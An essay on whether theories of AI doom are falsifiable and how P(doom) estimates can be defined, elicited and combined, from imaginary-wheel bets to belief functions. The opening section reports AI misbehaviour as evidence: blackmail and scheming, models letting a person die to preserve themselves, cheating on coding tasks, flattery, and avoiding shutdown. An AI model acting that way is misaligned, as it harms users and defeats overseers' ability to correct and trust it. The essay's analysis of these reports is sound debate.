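### Do theories of doom predict anything sooner?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), founders of the AI company Mechanize, argue that the best-known theory of AI doom predicts nothing that people could check in time. They are criticizing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods will give AI systems alien preferences, and that superintelligent systems with those preferences would kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues don't demand to see a hostile superintelligence, but they call a theory with no testable predictions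 about earlier systems "functionally unfalsifiable".

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from earlier systems. They list six kinds of behaviour that they say fit a theory of alien drives:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people and schemed.
- Several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves in an invented scenario.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok made antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler".
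- ChatGPT flattered its users excessively after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all these things too, so the list fits a theory of human drives better. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. answers that few people would respond to a badly written instruction by playing MechaHitler, and that GPT-4o's fascination with spirals looks like a truly alien drive. S.K. adds that human drives in an AI would be little comfort, given what humans have done to one another.

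The list of behaviours can't settle the argument between the alien-drives and human-drives theories, because nobody wrote down beforehand how likely each behaviour was under each theory. If people had assigned something like the spirals a 20% probability under the alien-drives theory and 5% under the human-drives theory, observing them would have multiplied the odds in favour of the alien-drives theory by four.

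Both sides also say the absence of an AI plot to kill everyone fits their view. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI every day, in situations its training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting. They compare suspecting such friendly systems to suspecting that a co-worker's home-made cookies are poisoned. S.K. objects that no current model could survive without people, so a hostile one would gain nothing by attacking now. If S.K. is right, a doom theory and a safety theory both predict no attack in the years before AI is much stronger, as the essay on non-canonical probabilities assumes.

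Defenders of the doom theory often say that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is less than one in a billion billion. Similarly, a weak chess player can't predict a strong program's moves but can predict that it will win. Critics answer that knowledge of an endpoint usually brings some knowledge of the path. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky next month. They also reject the chess comparison because it assumes that AI systems will act as a single opponent in a game against humanity.

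How much a correct prediction supports a view depends on what its opponents expected. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* reports that large models have begun to deceive, scheme and avoid shutdown, a possibility the AI researcher Yann LeCun had once scoffed at. That is evidence against people who thought such behaviour was fantasy. It is much weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's view over that of someone who expected the same behaviour but thought developers would keep it under control.

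Some predictions that people credit to the doom theorists were already common knowledge. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues cites a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. Anyone familiar with such results could have predicted that later systems would exploit their rewards.

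Looking back at the predictions doesn't produce a clear winner either. *How prescient was the early AI safety community* used Claude in 2026 to assess documents the community wrote before 2015. Claude's main conclusion was that Yudkowsky was "simultaneously the most wrong and the most prescient person in the room". The outcome of a bet on whether the early community was right would therefore depend heavily on which predictions the judge counted.

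Unfalsifiable arguments can still be correct. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* agrees that the arguments for existential risk are unfalsifiable but doesn't reject the risk for that reason. It is wary of high probabilities of doom, partly because pessimists' arguments differ so much from one another.

A Sceptic can still catch one kind of error without waiting to see whether doom happens. As with ARC's estimator, a Forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities the Forecaster might give later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a Forecaster gives doom a 50% chance, thinks there is a 25% chance that a scheming model will be discovered this year, and would raise the probability of doom to 60% if one were. If none is discovered, the Forecaster must lower that probability to about 47%. Anyone who would count the discovery of a scheming model as evidence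 for doom must therefore count a year without one as evidence against it. Likewise, an optimist who becomes more confident each time a new model turns out to be harmless must become less confident when one does not.

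## What a number can mean when no bet backs it

A person can give doom a 10% probability for years without ever facing a bet that could show it to be wrong. The number may still describe which bets the person would refuse, or how they would choose between the world's present course and some other gamble. People disagree sharply about the separate question of whether governments should act on such a number.

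### Exchanging the world for a wheel

One definition of P(doom) uses an imaginary wheel with a losing section that covers a fraction *w* of it. Anyone who spins the wheel exchanges the world's present course for the result, which is doom if the wheel stops in the losing section and a future without doom otherwise. A person who would spin at one value of *w* would also spin at any smaller value, so they switch from spinning to refusing at a single value, which is their P(doom). Someone who would spin at 9% but refuse at 11% has a P(doom) of about 10%.

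The wheel's prize is the future itself, so nobody has to collect any money, as they would with a ticket on extinction. Nobody has to wait until 2100 or appoint a judge to settle it either, because the answer describes a preference the person has today.

But the answer also depends on how good or bad the person thinks each outcome would be. Give the wheel's good result a value of 1 and its bad result a value of 0. On the present course, let *p* be the probability of doom, *g* the average value of the futures without doom and *d* the average value of the futures with it. The person is indifferent between spinning and not spinning when

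$$1-w=(1-p)\,g+p\,d\quad\Longrightarrow\quad w=1-(1-p)\,g-p\,d$$

Four people who all give doom a probability of 10% could therefore give very different answers:

| What the person expects of the present course | *g* | *d* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same two outcomes as on the wheel | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| Many poor futures even without doom | 0.8 | 0 | 28% |
| A milder doom, in which people live on without power | 1 | 0.5 | 5% |
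| Futures better than the wheel's good result | 1.2 | 0 | Never spins |

The fourth person would refuse even a wheel with no losing section, because the formula gives −8%. A questioner can fix this by changing what the wheel delivers. If it stops in the losing section, the world gets one of the dooms the person already expects. Otherwise it gets one of the futures without doom. Within each group, the relative probabilities stay as they are now. The values then cancel and *w* equals *p*. It is unclear whether anyone can really picture that choice, and some people would refuse to gamble with humanity at any odds.

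The other weakness is harder to repair. Suppose an outsider answers 10%, and an employee who has seen alarming test results thinks the right figure is 40%. If tickets priced at 0.10 could pay out, the employee would buy them and the outsider would lose money. With an imaginary wheel, the employee has nothing to buy, so the outsider can say 10% just to sound reasonable without losing money.

The wheel does connect the number to other choices. Suppose a policy would halve the probability of doom but make every future without doom slightly worse. Someone with a P(doom) of 10% should accept a loss of up to 5.3% of those futures' value, while someone at 1% should accept only about 0.5%. If the first person rejects even a 1% loss, they either didn't mean the 10% or haven't thought through what it implies.

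### A range as two prices

Many people would spin the wheel at 1%, refuse at 40% and not know what to do in between. A single probability can't express this indecision, but a range with separate buying and selling prices can. *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions* (Kerkvliet and Meester, 2017) defines the degree of belief in an event as the highest price a person would pay for a ticket on it.

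Kerkvliet and Meester give the example of a man who claims to be a child's father, before anyone has done a DNA test. With no evidence either way, a person can refuse to pay anything for a ticket that pays out if he is the father, and also for one that pays out if he is not. Ordinary probabilities can't both be zero here, because the two must add up to one. Kerkvliet and Meester prove that a person who prices the tickets separately still avoids a sure loss if the prices meet a few consistency conditions, such as that anyone who would accept each of two bets on its own must also accept both together.

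Zhao and Ermon (2021), in *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions*, work out exactly which bets a range commits someone to. Let *Y* be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. A Forecaster who says that the probability lies between μ − *c* and μ + *c* should accept any bet in which the Forecaster's loss is

$$b\,(Y-\mu)-|b|\,c$$

for any stake *b*. If *b* is positive, the opponent is buying *b* tickets at μ + *c*. If it is negative, the opponent is selling tickets to the Forecaster at μ − *c*. For a coin that lands heads between 40% and 60% of the time, the Forecaster should agree to win 6 dollars on heads and lose 4 on tails, and also to win 6 on tails and lose 4 on heads.

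An event on which tickets can pay, such as a serious AI incident at a particular company this year, shows how a wide range protects the Forecaster. Two informed bettors know the real chance, which is 30% in one case and 2% in the other. The company can spend $600,000 on a safeguard that would prevent a $20 million loss, which is worthwhile if the probability of an incident is above 3%.

| Forecast | Buys at | Sells at | Bettor's gain per ticket if the chance is 30% | If it is 2% | Buy the safeguard? |
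|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 | Yes |
| 5% to 15% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 1% to 40% | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | No answer |
| 0% to 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No answer |

The bettors can't profit from the third forecast, and the company learns little from it, because the Forecaster refuses every trade between 1 cent and 40 cents. Zhao and Ermon point out that a forecaster usually can't guarantee that a range contains the real chance in an individual case, unless the range runs from 0 to 1.

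A weaker guarantee is possible over many bets. The Forecaster widens its probability ranges after losing money and narrows them after making it. If stakes are capped, its average loss per bet shrinks towards zero, even against bettors who know more and are trying to exploit it. Progress may be slow, because the guaranteed limit on the average loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of bets, so cutting it to a tenth takes more than 10,000 times as many. An insurer that covers thousands of AI deployments could use this method, but a person with one forecast of doom would have no earlier losses to learn from.

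Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person may have a range of probabilities for an event instead of a single one. Peter Walley, who developed much of the theory of imprecise probabilities, thought that scarce evidence calls for them. Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* that perfectly rational people always have exact probabilities. Suppose someone offers you two bets in turn on the same event. The first wins 15 dollars if the event occurs and loses 10 if it does not. The second loses 10 dollars if the event occurs and wins 15 if it does not. Together they pay 5 dollars whatever happens. Anyone with a single probability accepts at least one, because the first is attractive above 40% and the second below 60%. But someone whose range is 10% to 90% may refuse both and miss the guaranteed 5 dollars.

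Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga assumes too much and that people who hold ranges of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. For example, a person who knows that both bets will be offered can judge them together and accept both. I find this convincing. Even a person who refuses both bets only misses a gain, which is less serious than a sure loss.

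Sponsors who want honest ranges also need to pay forecasters differently. An ordinary proper scoring rule rewards a single number, so a forecaster torn between 1% and 40% does best by reporting an average. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) explains that a rule for ranges must account for every probability the forecaster considers possible.

### Should governments use P(doom)?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a government has to be able to justify its restrictions to people who disagree with it. A forecaster could persuade those people in three ways, and they think all three fail for extinction from AI:

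- Past cases. Car insurers have data on similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which data they use. Nothing that has already happened resembles extinction from AI that closely.
- A theory. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with the record of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of technology and politics.
- A track record. Skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to extinction.

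Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that the estimates vary widely. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Officials may not know how to interpret the numbers either. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. For Narayanan and Kapoor, an optimistic figure would be about a thousand times smaller.

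Their claim that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare events is too strong. They imagine two forecasters who both know every event's true probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, it takes about 100 million forecasts to tell them apart with the logarithmic score. But a Sceptic could choose only questions about rare events and bet directly against the forecasts of 1%. If the true probabilities were evenly spaced between 0 and 1%, a Sceptic who knew them and used Kelly's stakes would typically multiply their money by 100 after about 1,800 questions. Such bets can reveal a general habit of overestimating rare events, but they can't show whether the forecaster overestimates the risk of extinction from AI.

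A reader of the essay raises a more basic objection, that the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident of that. An official who refuses to name a number still implies one by choosing a policy. For example, an official who rejects a policy that would halve the probability of doom, at the cost of 1% of the value of every other future, is acting as if that probability were below about 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader would add that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

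Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani, who host the podcast Increments, go further and deny that such numbers are probabilities. They follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people propose bold theories and try to refute them. They object to calling the strength of a belief a probability and comparing it with figures that come from data, though they don't mind someone rating a belief on a ten-point scale. Their main target is Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which puts the risk from AI this century at 1 in 10 and the risk from asteroids and comets at about 1 in a million. The AI figure comes from one person's judgement, while the asteroid and comet figure comes from counting objects in space. They would rather discuss the reasons for a belief than put a number on it, since two people who say 1 in 10 and 1 in 50 will have to discuss their reasons anyway.

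*Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, by Chugg and Masrani, responds to Scott Alexander's defence of one-off probabilities on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Alexander argues that numbers are clearer than words, since reaching Pluto by 2050 and reaching the Andromeda galaxy by 2050 are both "very unlikely" but not equally so. He also describes a forecasting team, Samotsvety, and says that events it gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time. He argues that an oil trader would do better using the team's figure for a president's impeachment than a random one. If somebody insists that the figure isn't a probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way.

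This is a good answer to Chugg and Masrani for questions that eventually settle. The 17% didn't come from a table of past cases, but people can still check it and profit from it. They could do the same with ratings on Chugg and Masrani's ten-point scale. If events that someone rates 8 out of 10 happen 80% of the time, the ratings already work as probabilities.

We have much less reason to trust estimates of P(doom). Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that calibration is a property of a forecaster's whole set of forecasts, not of any single estimate. We trust the 17% because the same people said 17% about many other events with short deadlines. There is no such set of forecasts for P(doom), and in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions barely correlated with beliefs about long-term risk. The essay also argues that calling the number a "shmrobability" doesn't help,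 because it is either a rough guide that people should stop using in expected value calculations or a serious input to policy that needs evidence to match.

Alexander's treatment of ignorance is also hard to accept. He says that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. But the answer depends on how they divide up the possibilities. Doom gets 50% if the options are "doom" and "no doom", but two thirds if they are "extinction", "permanent loss of control" and "neither", because the first two both count as doom. Someone who knew nothing could avoid this problem by giving a range of 0% to 100%. Alexander replies that nobody is that ignorant, since we know that most technologies don't destroy the world.

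Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that one-off events can have probabilities, and object only to governments relying on probabilities of AI catastrophe. Alexander compares saying that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gives a 20% chance of catastrophe to saying that climatologists believe in global warming. In both cases, the listener learns that an expert has arguments worth reading. I think that is the right way to treat a P(doom), but climatologists can also point to measured temperatures that their models predicted, while Bengio has no record of AI catastrophes to support his estimate.

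### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a May brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends asking experts two more questions along with the probability. How strong is the evidence that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? The answers give a triplet [*C*, *N*, *I*], for certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance, which add up to 1. Lohn then uses three quantities:

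$$\text{Belief}=C\qquad\quad\text{Plausibility}=1-N\qquad\quad\text{Probability}=\frac{C}{C+N}$$

He explains them with a die. You have seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. The triplet for rolling a star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is therefore 1/6, Plausibility is 4/6 and the probability is 1/3.

These are also prices. On Kerkvliet and Meester's reading, you would buy star tickets at up to 1/6 and sell them at 4/6 or more. A bettor who has seen all six faces can't expect to profit, because the real chance is somewhere between those prices. If you had quoted 1/3 for both buying and selling, and all three hidden faces had stars, that bettor would gain an average of 1/3 per ticket. Shafer, who developed the theory of Belief in the 1970s, also gives it a one-sided version of his testing reading: nobody will get rich by selling you tickets at your Belief. (His paper has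 the bettor buying, but the argument works only for selling.)

Lohn uses the triplets to show what a single number can leave out. In the 2023 project that paired "concerned" and "skeptic" forecasters, the two sides' first estimates were 25% and 0.1%. The triplets [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] produce exactly those probabilities. If these triplets described the forecasters' beliefs, both sides would see the same evidence for catastrophe, and their 250-fold disagreement would be entirely about the evidence against it. Lohn doubts that they believed this, but nobody asked them the questions that would show whether they did.

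His main example combines two experts who say 15% and 20%. The result depends on what they mean by the remaining 85% and 80%. If they mean ignorance, neither has any evidence against catastrophe. The combined ignorance is what remains if neither expert's evidence holds, so

$$\text{Belief}=1-0.85\times 0.80=0.32$$

and Plausibility is 1. If they mean certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the experts partly contradict each other. They agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on safety with weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance:

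| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of safety | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of safety | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

The same two statements can therefore support a Belief of 32% or of 3%, depending on which rule the analyst chooses. This is a good reason to ask experts what they mean, but it also shows how much the choice of rule matters. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, but AI experts read many of the same papers. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for people who interpret the same evidence differently. If two experts have Beliefs of 4.5% and 6% and each reports 70% ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a combined Belief of 7.8% and logarithmic pooling gives 5.2%.

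Dempster's rule can also go badly wrong when experts disagree. In an adaptation of a medical example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one expert gives 99% to a flourishing future and 1% to extinction, and another gives 99% to a permanent dictatorship and 1% to extinction. Extinction is the only outcome both consider possible, so the rule assigns it 100%. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce paradoxes and that experts may be less accurate with Belief and Plausibility than with probabilities, which they have practised more. His main aim is to communicate risk better, not to measure it more accurately.

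I think the two extra questions are worth asking, but the numbers need as much justification as a P(doom) does. You can calculate your ignorance about the die because you know it has six faces, but nobody knows how many possible outcomes the future of AI has, so an expert who reports 99.6% ignorance is guessing too. Lohn expects that high ignorance may produce alarmingly large Plausibility figures and lead to stronger policy. One of his triplets for the concerned group, [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], gives catastrophe a Plausibility of 99.7%, but it also gives the absence of catastrophe 99.9%.
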